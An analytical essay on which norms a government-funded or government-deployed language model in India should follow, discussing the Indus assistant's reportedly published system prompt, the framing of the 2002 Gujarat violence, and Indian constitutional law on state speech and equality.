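# Whose norms a government-deployed language model should follow in a linguistically and religiously diverse democracy

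## How a model's behaviour is specified, and what changes when a government deploys it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies and universities turn these programs into assistants that answer questions, draft letters and explain official forms. Governments have started to fund some models, buy access to others and use a few in public services. India has chosen to support twenty proposals for new models. Switzerland has backed Apertus, a model whose charter is drawn from constitutional values, and the United States requires a kind of neutrality in the models its federal government buys.

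Every assistant needs someone to write rules for how it behaves. These rules determine which requests the model refuses, in full or in part, what it calls a riot whose causes people still dispute, and whether it presents a miracle as an event or as a belief. The written rules and the training targets together form the model's behaviour specification. Citizens who differ in faith and language will also disagree about these rules, and a state that pays for a model, or uses it to answer the public, supports one version of them with its money or authority.

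### The layers at which behaviour is set

The earliest choices concern data. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar et al., 2025) reports that the first model from BharatGen, an Indian government-funded programme, started with a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, 3.48 trillion in English and 1.52 trillion in Hindi. Nobody writes down a norm at this stage, but the developer chooses the text, and the model picks up whatever habits the text contains, such as the word newspapers usually use for a particular riot.

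The next step is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on sample requests paired with good answers. Decisions about religion are easier to see at this stage. Pundalik and colleagues removed samples that were "offensive, casteist, or politically or religiously sensitive in the Indian context". They then had Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score the rest for relevance, fluency, helpfulness and fit between request and answer, and kept only those with full marks on all four. For specifically Indian material, they used DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, to turn Indian sources into questions and answers. One source was DharmaWiki, a collection of entries on Sanatana Dharma, a name many Hindus give their own tradition. The main sources they list for this set include no counterpart for any other faith.

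A list of sources is not enough to establish whether that tilts the model's answers. Filtering sensitive examples out of fine-tuning does not make a model neutral on sensitive subjects, because its answers will probably then depend on what it picked up in pre-training.

Human raters can also shape a model directly. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025), from the Indian company Krutrim, presents 22,500 sample answers and 100,000 preference examples in ten Indian languages. Its scheme includes a category for contentious Indian questions, with headings for religions, languages, states, politicians and geopolitics. If a prompt counts as unsafe, the model should refuse politely or give a harmless reply. Annotators could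 rewrite an answer for tone or context even when it already met every formal requirement, so they had discretion within the company's categories. An annotator's faith and mother tongue could plausibly have a large effect on the examples under "religions".

Some developers also train against a written text. Anthropic describes the values it intends for its model, Claude, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it calls the final authority on that vision. In one common method of training on such a text, a second language model, called a judge model, scores the first one's answers against the text, and training favours the answers that score well. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a comparable document with a built-in ranking. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions on serious harm, apply to everyone. Defaults hold until a developer or user changes them, and some are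 easier to change than others. A casual hint is enough to shift the tone, but a user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it explicitly. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the document, partly because no training process can cover every situation.

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, took a similar approach. Its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes safety training on both standard and India-specific risks, guided by "an internal model specification inspired by public frontier model constitutions". The company paired hostile prompts with answers that complied with that specification. Because the specification is internal, outsiders cannot read it and object to it as they can with OpenAI's rules.

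All of this happens before anyone uses the model, whereas the system prompt applies during use. It is a set of standing instructions that whoever runs the product places ahead of the user's first message. It is usually far shorter than a constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put Anthropic's document at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for one of its models. A system prompt is also easy to change. According to an article in Lawfare, such prompts may change rapidly, and labs other than Anthropic keep theirs private.

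Finally, an operator can put a separate filter around the model. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, built one for ten Indian languages and English. It is a small model that labels the user's prompt and the assistant's answer as safe or unsafe and names which of 23 categories of harm applies. The training data include references to religion, caste and social identity. Most of the source material was in English, but the culturally specific part was in Hindi, and they used Google Translate to translate it into Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam and the other languages. The filter therefore applies to Tamil speakers a view of cultural harm that was first written in Hindi.

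Different parties control these layers. The developer chooses the data and the training text and hires the raters. The operator, which may be a different company or a public office, writes the system prompt and picks the filter. Users can steer whatever the developer and operator leave open. A user who receives a refusal usually cannot tell which layer produced it.

### What a government gets for its money

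A state-backed model is one that a government has funded, subsidised, bought or deployed. These arrangements give the government very different amounts of influence over it.

India relies mainly on subsidies. The IndiaAI Mission, which the Union Cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion) over five years, according to a white paper by Jain and Thakur at the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India. About 44 per cent is for computing capacity. A call for model proposals had drawn 506 entries by April 2025, and the government first chose four, including Sarvam's. By August 2026 it had chosen twenty and approved cheap computing for 237 projects, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models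 under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports the launch of the Chariot-1 models in late November.

The applicants keep the intellectual property. The state covers up to 40 per cent of the cost of the specialised chips for selected companies. In Sarvam's case, officials expected the government to receive a stake of 1 or 2 per cent in return, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. A stake that small would hardly let the government dictate a system prompt. The government could exert more influence by attaching conditions on the model's behaviour to the subsidy.

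BharatGen is closer to the state. The Department of Science and Technology approved 235 crore rupees for it before the IndiaAI Mission existed, the department's secretary told NDTV in *How BharatGen Is Building India's Sovereign AI Future*. A group of public institutes led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay develops the models, including PARAM-2, which covers 22 languages. BharatGen releases models that courts, hospitals, banks and government offices can install on their own machines, and runs no central chatbot for consumers. An office that installs a model can write its own instructions, add its own filter and, if it has the skill, train the model further.

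A government that adapts a commercial model gets less control over its behaviour. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia and sets out the limits that apply when OpenAI itself serves the public. Local versions may differ in language and tone, but not in the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires an omission, the reply must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Here the company's rules override the customer government's preferences, which some will find reassuring and others will consider an affront to self-government.

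Deployment is the third arrangement, and the one that citizens notice. A government-deployed model is one that officials or citizens use as part of a public service. MahaGPT, which the BharatGen consortium built for Maharashtra, is designed for this kind of use. It guides people through the state's administrative orders in Marathi and English, according to *AI for India* (2026), an article in IIT Madras's magazine *Shaastra*. Sarvam's assistant Indus is the company's own product, though it runs on a model that Sarvam trained with subsidised computing. Public money went into both, but only a government-deployed assistant answers on behalf of a public office.

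### Regulator, speaker, provider

The kind of backing does not determine which role the state is playing, and what a citizen can complain about depends on that role. Suppose an assistant declines a student's request to draft a speech urging her state to repeal its ban on cow slaughter. Many Hindus hold the cow sacred, and most Indian states restrict its slaughter.

If the state has ordered a private company to block such requests, it is regulating other people's speech. The student can ask whether the law allows the state to suppress this argument at all, and whether the state has also suppressed the opposing argument. The second question is about viewpoint neutrality, the requirement that the state not favour one side of a dispute when it regulates or hosts speech.

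When the same assistant explains the agriculture ministry's policy on the ministry's website, the state is speaking for itself. Lawyers call this government speech, meaning expression that the law attributes to the state and not to a private person. It doesn't silence the student, who can write her speech somewhere else. That leaves open whether the ministry ought to have a position on the subject, and how firmly it may press that position on people who don't share the belief behind it.

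A public university might instead offer the assistant to every student as a writing aid. The state is then providing a service, and the test is whether the assistant would have drafted a speech in favour of the ban. It is ordinary for a ministry to have a view on cattle, but a writing aid that helps only one side of the college debate treats students unequally, even if its refusal is word for word the same as the one on the ministry's site.

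Real systems will combine these roles. An assistant that explains government orders to the public, for example, speaks for the state and serves citizens at the same time.

### Whose values

Indian officials have repeatedly said that the country's models should reflect its values. Launching BharatGen's multilingual model, the science minister, Jitendra Singh, called for AI "deeply rooted in Indian values and ethos", as quoted in Outlook Business' *India Launches BharatGen*. An earlier official statement, the Department of Science and Technology's *Launch of BharatGen*, includes cultural preservation among the aims and says the project's focus on Indian data strengthens India's control over its "narrative". Jain and Thakur, in a paper that states it is not formal policy, want models governed consistently with the country's values, laws and security interests. BharatGen's director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan,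 was the most specific about when models acquire values, telling Shaastra that India must control "the values embedded in post-training", meaning the stages after pre-training.

None of these statements specifies whose values count as Indian when Indians disagree. In the 2011 census, the last that India completed, about 80 per cent of people were Hindu, 14 per cent Muslim, 2.3 per cent Christian and 1.7 per cent Sikh, with smaller numbers of Buddhists, Jains and others. The Constitution's Eighth Schedule lists 22 "scheduled languages". Hindi is the largest, but it was the mother tongue of only about 44 per cent of people, even counting the dialects that the census groups under it. Many languages are not on the list, including Ho, which is spoken in Jharkhand. A Ho speaker told Shaastra that Hindi and Santhali, both scheduled, are crowding it out online.

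There are at least six places from which a model's norms might come.

- **The constitution and statutes.** They are public, they bind the government too, and a known procedure exists for changing them. They are also mostly silent on what an assistant should say. A law that permits a joke gives no guidance on whether a public office should write it.
- **The government of the day.** Voters chose it and can remove it, which is more than anyone can say for a software company. It also has an interest in how a model describes its own record.
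- **The majority.** This depends on where one draws the boundary. In 2011 Hindus were a majority of the country, Sikhs of Punjab, Muslims of Jammu and Kashmir, and Christians of Nagaland. No language had a national majority.
- **Each religious or linguistic community.** Believers know their own tradition better than an engineer does. But communities contain dissenters, and it is often unclear who may speak for them or even who belongs. Prasanta Ghosh, who collects speech data across India, told Shaastra that a speaker of Angika may report speaking Maithili, because of social perception. One Indian fairness test that Jain and Thakur describe covers 85 identity groups.
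- **The individual user.** Letting people choose works well for tone, or for someone who wants devotional language. It works less well when the answer concerns other people, or when an office owes everyone the same answer.
- **The developer.** If nobody else writes the rules, the developer does so by default. It has the technical knowledge and no public mandate.

OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make when values conflict, and so rejects a seventh option, which is to let a sufficiently clever model work out the right norms for itself. The argument seems right, at least for disputes like these, where well-informed people have disagreed for generations.

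In practice the six are always combined, and the disagreement is over which takes priority. OpenAI's document puts the company's hard rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A state that deploys a model also needs an order of priority, and has to be able to defend it to people who would have chosen a different one.

### Three requests

Three requests make the difficulty concrete.

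The first is "Was the violence in Gujarat in 2002 a pogrom?" That February, a fire on a train at Godhra, in the western state of Gujarat, killed 59 people, most of them Hindu pilgrims. By the official count, the violence that followed killed more than a thousand people, about three quarters of them Muslims. "Pogrom" implies that the authorities organised the killing or let it happen. Narendra Modi, now prime minister, was the state's chief minister at the time, so a model backed by the central government is being asked about that government's head.

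The second is "Write a comic verse about a sacred figure for a college magazine". The user wants help with their own creative writing, and no fact is in dispute. Whether the verse would be affectionate or insulting depends on the figure, what the verse says and who reads it, and traditions differ widely in how much humour they allow.

The third is "Does my religion require this practice?", which a user might ask a public-service assistant about wearing a head covering in an examination hall or taking leave for a fast. Scripture, clergy, family custom and the courts may each support a different answer, and the assistant's reply comes from the state.

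## India: the published instructions of the Indus assistant

Indus is Sarvam AI's general-purpose chatbot. In February 2026, soon after its launch, a pseudonymous blogger published what appeared to be its system prompt. The text included instructions on national pride, the authority of Indian courts and words such as "pogrom". In August the state government of Maharashtra approved Indus for about 2,500 of its officials. If the text is genuine, a company privately wrote rules about some of India's most disputed events for an assistant built partly with public money and now used by a state government.

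### From subsidy to government office

Sarvam's *India's sovereign large language model*, which announced the company's selection under the IndiaAI Mission, promised a model that could reason, work by voice and speak Indian languages fluently, ready for use by the whole population. The company's support in money and computing came to 246.72 crore rupees (about 2.5 billion), according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a background note from the government's press office. There is no public evidence that the government wrote Sarvam's instructions or asked for them. That doesn't settle much, since a company that relies on ministries for chips and contracts has its own reasons not to offend them. (Whether fundamental rights bind a private company in this position is a separate legal question.)

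Business Today's *Indus by Sarvam* (2026) reported that Indus appeared in Google's app store on 19 February 2026 with a waiting list, and that users could start chatting the next day. It ran on Sarvam's largest model, which has 105 billion parameters. Northeast Herald's *Battle of the bots* quoted a launch statement in which Sarvam described Indus as proof that India could own not only AI models but also "the data and interface layers", the latter of which includes the system prompt.

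The evidence for what the prompt contained is thin, because it comes from one blogger who did not use a real name. Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, quoted the lines about courts and "pogrom" in two slightly different wordings. One of them pointed out that the text broke off just after a heading for "critical rules", so the missing part could qualify what came before it. Sarvam also said at launch that it was improving Indus every day, and it may have rewritten the prompt since. Another reader recalled an instruction that had shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism by Grok, the assistant from Musk's company xAI. xAI admitted that instruction and blamed an employee, but Sarvam does not appear to have confirmed or denied the Indus text.

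The state of Maharashtra had signed letters of intent with both OpenAI and Sarvam around the time of its 2026–27 budget, according to *Maharashtra partners OpenAI, Sarvam AI to boost state's tech ecosystem*. *Maharashtra Approves ₹11.26 Crore Sarvam AI Deployment* (Jha, 2026) reported the approval of Indus on 7 August. A committee under the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, had cleared the proposal. The deployment costs 5.63 crore rupees in the first year and 11.26 crore over two, according to Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Clears ₹11.26 Cr Sarvam AI Deployment For Govt Departments*. The state pays 1,200 rupees per user per month, plus fees for professional services, set-up staff and maintenance. With 18 per cent tax, these items add up to almost exactly the first-year cost, so there seems to be no separate money for testing how the assistant answers on contested subjects,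 although the fee for professional services might cover some of it.

Officials can use Indus to draft notes on files, analyse documents and prepare replies to requests under the Right to Information Act, which entitles citizens to see government records. Citizens will read its output in letters signed by an official. The same approval included a one-month trial of a Sarvam voice agent that would telephone tuberculosis patients directly, in local languages.

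The prompt in Maharashtra may not be the one that the blogger published. On 28 October the chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, launched a version called MahaIndus, which the state developed with Sarvam. Swarnim Pradesh (2026), a Hindi-language news site, describes its special features, including one that finds old government resolutions and traces later changes to them, and another that compares bids for public contracts. A product with new functions almost certainly has new instructions, but they need not replace the lines on history. (MahaIndus is also distinct from MAHA-AI, a platform that the government's own computing agency launched in June, as NIC Maharashtra's *Hon'ble Chief Minister of Maharashtra, launches MAHA-AI* (2026) records.)

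Sarvam says the deployment runs on systems that "the state can inspect", so Maharashtra can presumably read the prompt. A citizen would probably have to request it under the Right to Information Act, and the state could try to refuse on grounds of commercial confidence.

### Pride, premises and foreign words

The published instructions made national pride the assistant's default outlook. This norm came from the developer. No statute requires it of a chatbot, but it resembles what officials and publicly funded researchers have said they want. BharatGen's director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, told Shaastra that sovereign systems should reflect "India's own philosophical traditions and social realities".

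The instruction to be proud responds to a real grievance. Varma (2025) argued in *The AI Bias Against India* that Western data had biased Grok against the country. The article appeared in Organiser, a weekly linked to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, the largest Hindu nationalist organisation. Even readers who don't share the weekly's politics can accept that a model trained mostly on foreign English text will pick up foreign habits. A Hacker News reader who mocked the Indus prompt had expected a rule against treating Indians as call-centre scammers, and thought such a rule would have been fair. That rule would correct a specific error, whereas an instruction to be proud applies whether or not there is an error.

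Pride in India is not limited to Hindus. In a Pew Research Center survey of almost 30,000 Indian adults, published in 2021, 95 per cent of Muslims said they were very proud to be Indian. But 64 per cent of Hindus said that being Hindu was very important to being "truly" Indian. Most citizens could probably accept an assistant that spoke warmly of the country. They would disagree about what deserved that warmth once someone asked about a Mughal emperor, a demolished mosque or the insurgency in Kashmir. Pride in a country also easily becomes reluctance to criticise its government, which is a particular problem for an assistant that helps officials answer requests for records.

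The instruction to challenge loaded premises is much easier to defend. A loaded question assumes something that the asker ought to prove. "Why did Modi order the killings in 2002?" assumes that he ordered them, and "Why do Muslims always start riots?" makes the worse assumption that Muslims always do. An honest assistant should question both. Questioning such assumptions is part of ordinary careful reasoning and isn't specific to any community, so citizens of any faith could accept the norm, provided that the assistant applies it evenly.

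The pride instruction makes even treatment less likely, because an assistant inclined to protect India's reputation will tend to challenge the assumptions in hostile questions and accept them in flattering ones. An auditor could check this by writing pairs of questions with equally doubtful premises, one unfavourable to India or its government and one favourable, and counting how often the assistant challenges each.

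Readers on Hacker News quoted two wordings of the instruction on terminology. One says the assistant must not adopt "pogrom", "ethnic cleansing" or "genocide" from foreign organisations or media as its own framing. The other adds the reason that these terms are "not findings of Indian courts". A related line forbids presenting foreign travel bans and sanctions as authoritative assessments, on the grounds that they are political decisions.

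The line on travel bans is right but incomplete. The best-known example is probably the American decision in 2005 to deny Narendra Modi a visa over the events in Gujarat. A government can refuse a visa without hearing both sides, and it can later reverse its decision, as the United States did when Modi became prime minister. An assistant should mention the ban when it is relevant, without treating it as proof of guilt.

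The rule on vocabulary is harder to justify. It sorts descriptions by the nationality of whoever used them, which has little to do with their accuracy, and in the case of Gujarat the sorting doesn't work. Ashutosh Varshney, an Indian-born political scientist at an American university, called the 2002 violence a pogrom. So did Raheel Dhattiwala and Michael Biggs in a 2012 article, which found that the killing was worst where the ruling party faced the closest electoral competition. Dhattiwala is Indian but was then at Oxford, so it is unclear whether she counts as a foreign source.

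The rule also affects more cases than its critics tend to notice. Many Sikhs call the killing of Sikhs in Delhi in 1984 a genocide. Many Hindus use the same word, or "ethnic cleansing", for the violence that drove the Pandits, a Hindu minority, out of the Kashmir valley around 1990. An assistant that followed the instruction consistently would default to milder words in all these cases, so in principle it treats the faiths alike. But this default favours the state over its citizens, because in each case the stronger word implies that the authorities took part or failed to protect people.

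### Indian courts as the default frame

The most serious instruction required the assistant to frame disputed events primarily around the findings of courts and official commissions. In the version on Hacker News, rulings and Acts of Parliament are the "framework of record" and take precedence over foreign courts, international bodies and NGOs. The assistant is also told not to undermine a ruling by adding "though critics disagree".

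The norm here comes from public institutions, so citizens have more reason to accept it than they would the developer's taste or the majority's feelings. Courts hear both sides and publish their reasons, and a losing party can usually appeal. A Muslim widow and a Hindu politician appear before the same bench under the same law. A software company in Bengaluru has no comparable procedures, and citizens could fairly question its authority if it overrode the courts with its own reading of history.

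Fairness to individuals is another reason. People have accused Modi of grave crimes. A team of investigators appointed by the Supreme Court found no evidence on which to prosecute him, and the Court upheld their report in 2022. An assistant that told millions of people he was guilty would do him a serious wrong.

Following the courts does not always favour the government either. In 2004 the Supreme Court ordered a retrial in the Best Bakery case, in which a mob had burned a bakery in Gujarat with people inside. It moved the trial to Maharashtra and compared those in power to modern-day Neros who had looked away. In 2024 it sent back to prison eleven men convicted of raping Bilkis Bano and murdering members of her family during the violence. The Gujarat government had released them early. An assistant that took the courts seriously would have to report all of this.

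A criminal court decides only whether the evidence proves particular charges against particular people beyond reasonable doubt. An acquittal means that the prosecution failed to prove its case. It does not establish that nothing happened or that nobody was responsible, and it isn't meant to tell historians what to call an event. For example, the Supreme Court in 2019 described the 1992 demolition of the Babri mosque at Ayodhya as a grave violation of the rule of law, and a trial court acquitted all 32 surviving defendants the following year. Both rulings are part of the record, and someone who read only the acquittals would misunderstand what happened to the mosque.

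The difficulty is worse for "genocide", because India ratified the Genocide Convention in 1959 but never made genocide an offence in its domestic criminal law. The Delhi High Court complained about this gap in 2018, when it convicted the politician Sajjan Kumar over the 1984 killings. An Indian criminal court therefore cannot convict anyone of genocide, whatever the facts. Excluding the word because no court has made that finding settles a historical question on the basis of a gap in the law.

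Rulings also change. In 2012 a trial court convicted Maya Kodnani, a legislator from Gujarat's ruling party, over the massacre at Naroda Patiya, where a mob killed 97 people. The High Court acquitted her in 2018. An assistant has to follow such changes, and should be able to tell a user that an appeal is pending or that lawyers dispute the reasoning. The ban on mentioning critics would prevent that. In 1976, during the Emergency, the Supreme Court held, with one judge dissenting, that people detained by the government could not challenge their detention in court. The Court formally overruled the decision in 2017, and hardly anyone now defends it. Before 2017, the Indus rule would have required an assistant to present the decision without mentioning its critics, including the dissenting judge.

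Commissions of inquiry have a weaker claim to deference than courts. A government chooses a commission's members and sets its terms, nobody has to act on its conclusions, and there is no ordinary appeal against them. After the train fire at Godhra, two inquiries under retired Supreme Court judges reached opposite conclusions about the cause. The Nanavati Commission, appointed by Modi's state government, found a planned attack. The Banerjee committee, appointed by a railway minister from a rival party, found an accident. The courts eventually favoured one account, as the Gujarat High Court later held that the railway inquiry was unlawful and a criminal court convicted 31 people of burning the train. Until then, an instruction to follow the commissions would not have helped an assistant choose between the two accounts.

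A narrower version of the instruction would keep most of its value. The assistant would always report what Indian courts had decided, including who was convicted or cleared and of what, and would never contradict those rulings as matters of law. It would treat commissions' findings as evidence and mention who appointed each commission. It could still report informed disagreement, from Indians and foreigners alike. People who distrust the courts could accept this because the assistant could include their objections, while those who trust the courts would still find every judgment in the answer.

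### Was the violence in Gujarat in 2002 a pogrom?

This question asks whether a word fits, so it has no loaded premise for the assistant to challenge, and the answer depends on what the word means. "Pogrom" is a Russian term that spread through reports of attacks on Jews in the Russian Empire in the 1880s. Contemporaries often assumed that the tsar's government had organised those attacks. Most historians now think it had not, although officials were often slow to stop the violence. Historians still call the attacks pogroms, but many people hear the word as an accusation of official planning. Much of the argument about Gujarat comes from this difference in how people understand the word.

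The Indian record on planning favours the state government. The Supreme Court's 2022 judgment held that the failures of some officials were not enough to infer a conspiracy at the top. The Nanavati Commission's final report, which the state published in 2019, found no evidence that any minister had incited the attacks.

The record is much more damaging to the authorities on whether they let the violence happen. In 2002 the National Human Rights Commission, a statutory Indian body, found a "comprehensive failure" by the state government to protect people's rights. The Delhi High Court went further in its 2018 judgment on the Delhi killings, listing Gujarat in 2002 among cases in which dominant political actors had led attacks on minorities with help from law enforcement agencies. The remark is not binding, because the case before the court was not about Gujarat, but it is an Indian court's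 description and comes close to what many people mean by "pogrom".

A fair reply could be quite short:

> It depends on whether a pogrom has to be planned by the government. Indian courts have not found that the state government planned the killing, and in 2022 the Supreme Court upheld an investigation that found no case against Narendra Modi, who was chief minister during the violence. But there is strong evidence that mobs attacked a minority and the authorities failed to stop them. About three quarters of the dead were Muslims, and India's National Human Rights Commission found that the state government had comprehensively failed to protect people. Many scholars call the violence a pogrom for that reason. Others reject the word because they think it implies official planning or ignores the 59 people who died in the train at Godhra.

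Read literally, the Indus instructions would allow the Supreme Court's ruling, and also the human rights commission's finding, because the commission is an Indian official body. They might exclude the sentence about scholars, since many of them work abroad and their view qualifies a ruling. Without that sentence, a user would learn what the institutions found but not why the word is in common use.

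Some citizens will dislike the reply anyway. A survivor who watched the police stand by may find "it depends" evasive. A supporter of the prime minister may object to any answer that doesn't rule out the word. But both could check every sentence against a public source, and neither would have to give up a belief to accept that the reply was accurate.

How Indus should answer also depends on the setting. A full answer like this one is appropriate for a student using the public app. If a Maharashtra official uses Indus to answer a request for police records from 2002, the reply should list the records and the legal grounds for withholding any of them, without choosing between "riot" and "pogrom". If the assistant added a sentence of pride or condemnation, it would attribute to the state a view that the state had not expressed.

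### How Indus answered

The blogger also gave the same few prompts to Indus and three foreign assistants (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT) and reported one answer from each assistant per prompt. Indus's handling of the word "pogrom" was closer to the others' than its instructions would suggest.

This is useful evidence against assuming that a model always follows its prompt. The habits that Sarvam's model acquired in training may have outweighed a few lines of instruction. The instructions also leave room for a fairly ordinary answer, as the draft reply shows. Or the result may have been luck, since assistants choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question in noticeably different ways. One answer per prompt isn't enough to distinguish a stable tendency from an accident, and so few prompts provide little evidence about other subjects. A Hacker News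 user who tried Sarvam's assistant on Indian politics also reported balanced answers, but that is one anonymous person's impression.

A better test is possible because Sarvam has released the underlying model for anyone to download. Researchers could run it with and without the published instructions, put each question in many phrasings and in all 22 scheduled languages, and collect dozens of answers to each. The questions should cover Delhi in 1984 and the Kashmiri Pandits as well as Gujarat, to distinguish a bias towards one community from a bias towards the state. This experiment would measure how the February text affects the model's answers, but it could not establish how MahaIndus responds to an official in Mumbai. For that, Maharashtra would have to publish the instructions it uses or let outsiders test the system.

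## Indian constitutional law: what the state may say and what it must leave open

India's Constitution limits what a government may do to citizens' speech and how it may treat their religions, and these limits can apply to Indus when Maharashtra gives the assistant to its officials. Judges developed most of the relevant law in cases about newspapers, television, schools and temples. No Indian court appears to have ruled on the output of a state-run language model, so applying these cases to one means arguing by analogy.

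In the India chapter of a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), the political scientist Sangeeta Mahapatra describes a patchwork of older speech laws and government advisories, with no dedicated AI law. Basic legal categories are also unsettled. In *Pushing the limits of free speech in the age of Grok*, Divan asks whether a company whose system generates content is a publisher or an "intermediary", the Indian legal term for a service that carries other people's material. Intermediaries are usually not liable for what their users post, because the law assumes that they are passive. That assumption is hard to apply to a chatbot, which composes its own replies, and would be even harder to apply to a ministry that had approved the chatbot's instructions.

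### A closed list of limits

Article 19(1)(a) gives every citizen the right to freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows the state to restrict that right by law if the restriction is reasonable and serves one of eight interests: India's sovereignty and integrity, its security, its good relations with other countries, public order, decency or morality, and the prevention of contempt of court, defamation and incitement to crime.

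The courts treat the list of grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2) as closed. In *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024), a Bombay High Court case about a government fact-check unit, Justice A.S. Chandurkar reviewed the main precedents, including *Sakal Papers* (1961) and *Kaushal Kishor* (2023). In *Sakal Papers*, the Supreme Court struck down a government scheme that tied the number of pages in a newspaper to its price, because Article 19(2) does not allow the state to restrict speech merely to benefit the general public. In *Kaushal Kishor*, five judges agreed that the state cannot add grounds to the list by invoking another fundamental right. The executive also cannot add grounds through departmental instructions.

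Several things that people want from a model's behaviour specification are missing from the list, including accuracy, politeness and national pride. A statute that forbade private assistants to use the word "pogrom" because it embarrassed the country would very probably fail. The government would have to show a danger to public order, or to another listed interest. (Public order is also the main basis for the criminal law on speech that stirs up hatred between communities.)

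The list is a weaker safeguard in practice than on paper. Sharma (2026), in *How Free is Free Speech in India?*, argues that governments now routinely use the exceptions to control speech. She reports that the ministry responsible for the internet issued about 27,000 orders to block online content between 2014 and 2020, and that the review committee reversed none of them.

Not every refusal by a ministry's assistant is unconstitutional, even though a system prompt is not a law and the refusal is often for a reason Article 19 does not list. Article 19 mainly protects a citizen from being stopped from speaking, and she can still write and publish the text herself if the assistant declines her request.

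The state doesn't need a specific law to speak. In *Ram Jawaya Kapur* (1955), private publishers challenged Punjab's takeover of school textbook publishing. The Supreme Court held that a government could print and sell books without such a law, as long as the legislature had approved the money and nobody's rights were infringed. By the same reasoning, a government can commission an assistant and decide what it is for.

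Uneven refusals are easier to challenge under Article 14. It guarantees equality before the law, and the courts have read it as a ban on arbitrary state action. If a public university's writing aid helps only one side of the debate on cow slaughter, a student on the other side can complain of unequal treatment without proving that the university silenced her.

### Who is bound

Most fundamental rights apply against "the State", which Article 12 defines to include the central and state governments, their legislatures, and "other authorities" under government control. The courts have argued for decades about how much control makes a body part of the State.

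The leading case is *Pradeep Kumar Biswas* (2002). An earlier ruling had placed the Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, which runs India's national laboratories, outside Article 12, so its employees could not enforce fundamental rights against it. Seven judges overruled that decision by five to two. The majority asked whether the facts, taken together, showed that the government dominated the body financially, functionally and administratively. The control had to be pervasive and particular to that body, so ordinary regulation would not count. The council met this test because the government had created it and paid for most of its work, and the prime minister was its president.

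The Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Zee Telefilms* (2005), when a broadcaster that had lost its television rights sued the Board of Control for Cricket in India, which runs the national team. The court held by three to two that the board was not the State, because the government owned no shares in it, gave it almost no money and had not granted its monopoly. The dissenters thought that a body choosing the team to represent India should follow the Constitution in doing so.

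Applied to language models, these tests give fairly clear results:

- **A ministry's chatbot.** The ministry is part of the government, so no test of control is needed. Buying the model from a company shouldn't change this, because the ministry chose to answer the public with it.
- **A model built at a public university.** IIT Bombay, which leads the BharatGen consortium, exists under an Act of Parliament and depends heavily on central funds. It almost certainly counts as the State. A private university with a research grant would not.
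- **A subsidised company.** Sarvam's cheap computing and the small stake that officials expected in return are a long way from domination. Unless there is control that the public cannot see, Sarvam is not the State.

The same model can therefore involve a private company in one use and the State in another. A student who opens the public Indus app is dealing with a private company, but she is dealing with the State when a Maharashtra official uses MahaIndus to draft a reply to her, even if both products run on identical software.

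A private company may still face constitutional claims. The majority in *Zee Telefilms* said that citizens could ask a High Court to review a private body's public functions, and telephoning tuberculosis patients for a state health department could well be one. In *Kaushal Kishor*, four of the five judges went further and held that citizens can also enforce their rights to speech and to life against private persons. It is hard to predict how that would apply to a chatbot. The company could reply that its own freedom includes choosing what its product says, and the judgment gives little guidance on weighing the two claims.

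### When the state owns the channel

In two judgments from the 1990s, Indian courts considered public bodies that had used their control of a means of communication to exclude someone. The courts were willing to tell these bodies what to carry. American courts have a doctrine that leaves governments largely free to choose their own messages, but Indian courts have not developed an equivalent.

In *Life Insurance Corporation v. Manubhai Shah* (1992), the Supreme Court required a state-owned insurer to print a critic's reply in its house magazine. Shah, a consumer activist in Gujarat, had published a study accusing the corporation of overcharging its policyholders. The corporation printed a rebuttal by one of its officers but refused to print Shah's rejoinder, on the ground that the magazine was an internal publication. The Court held that the corporation had to give readers both sides because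 it was the State, public money paid for the magazine, and any member of the public could subscribe.

The same judgment dealt with *Beyond Genocide*, a prize-winning documentary about the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal. Doordarshan, the state television service, refused to show it, arguing among other things that the film was out of date, lacked balance and might inflame feeling while compensation claims were in court. The Court rejected these reasons. It held that a publicly funded broadcaster controlled by the government needed valid grounds for its refusal, and that criticism of the government was not a valid ground.

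Shah won because the corporation had already attacked his work in print, and the Court did not give anyone a general right to space in official publications. An agriculture ministry's assistant can therefore explain the ministry's policy on cattle without adding its opponents' arguments, but if it disputes a named critic's findings, fairness would require it to report the critic's answer too. The corporation might have argued that it lacked the pages to print a reply, but a ministry could hardly argue this about a chatbot. A university's writing aid is closer to Doordarshan, since students use it to express their own views and the university would need a good reason to refuse to help express some of them.

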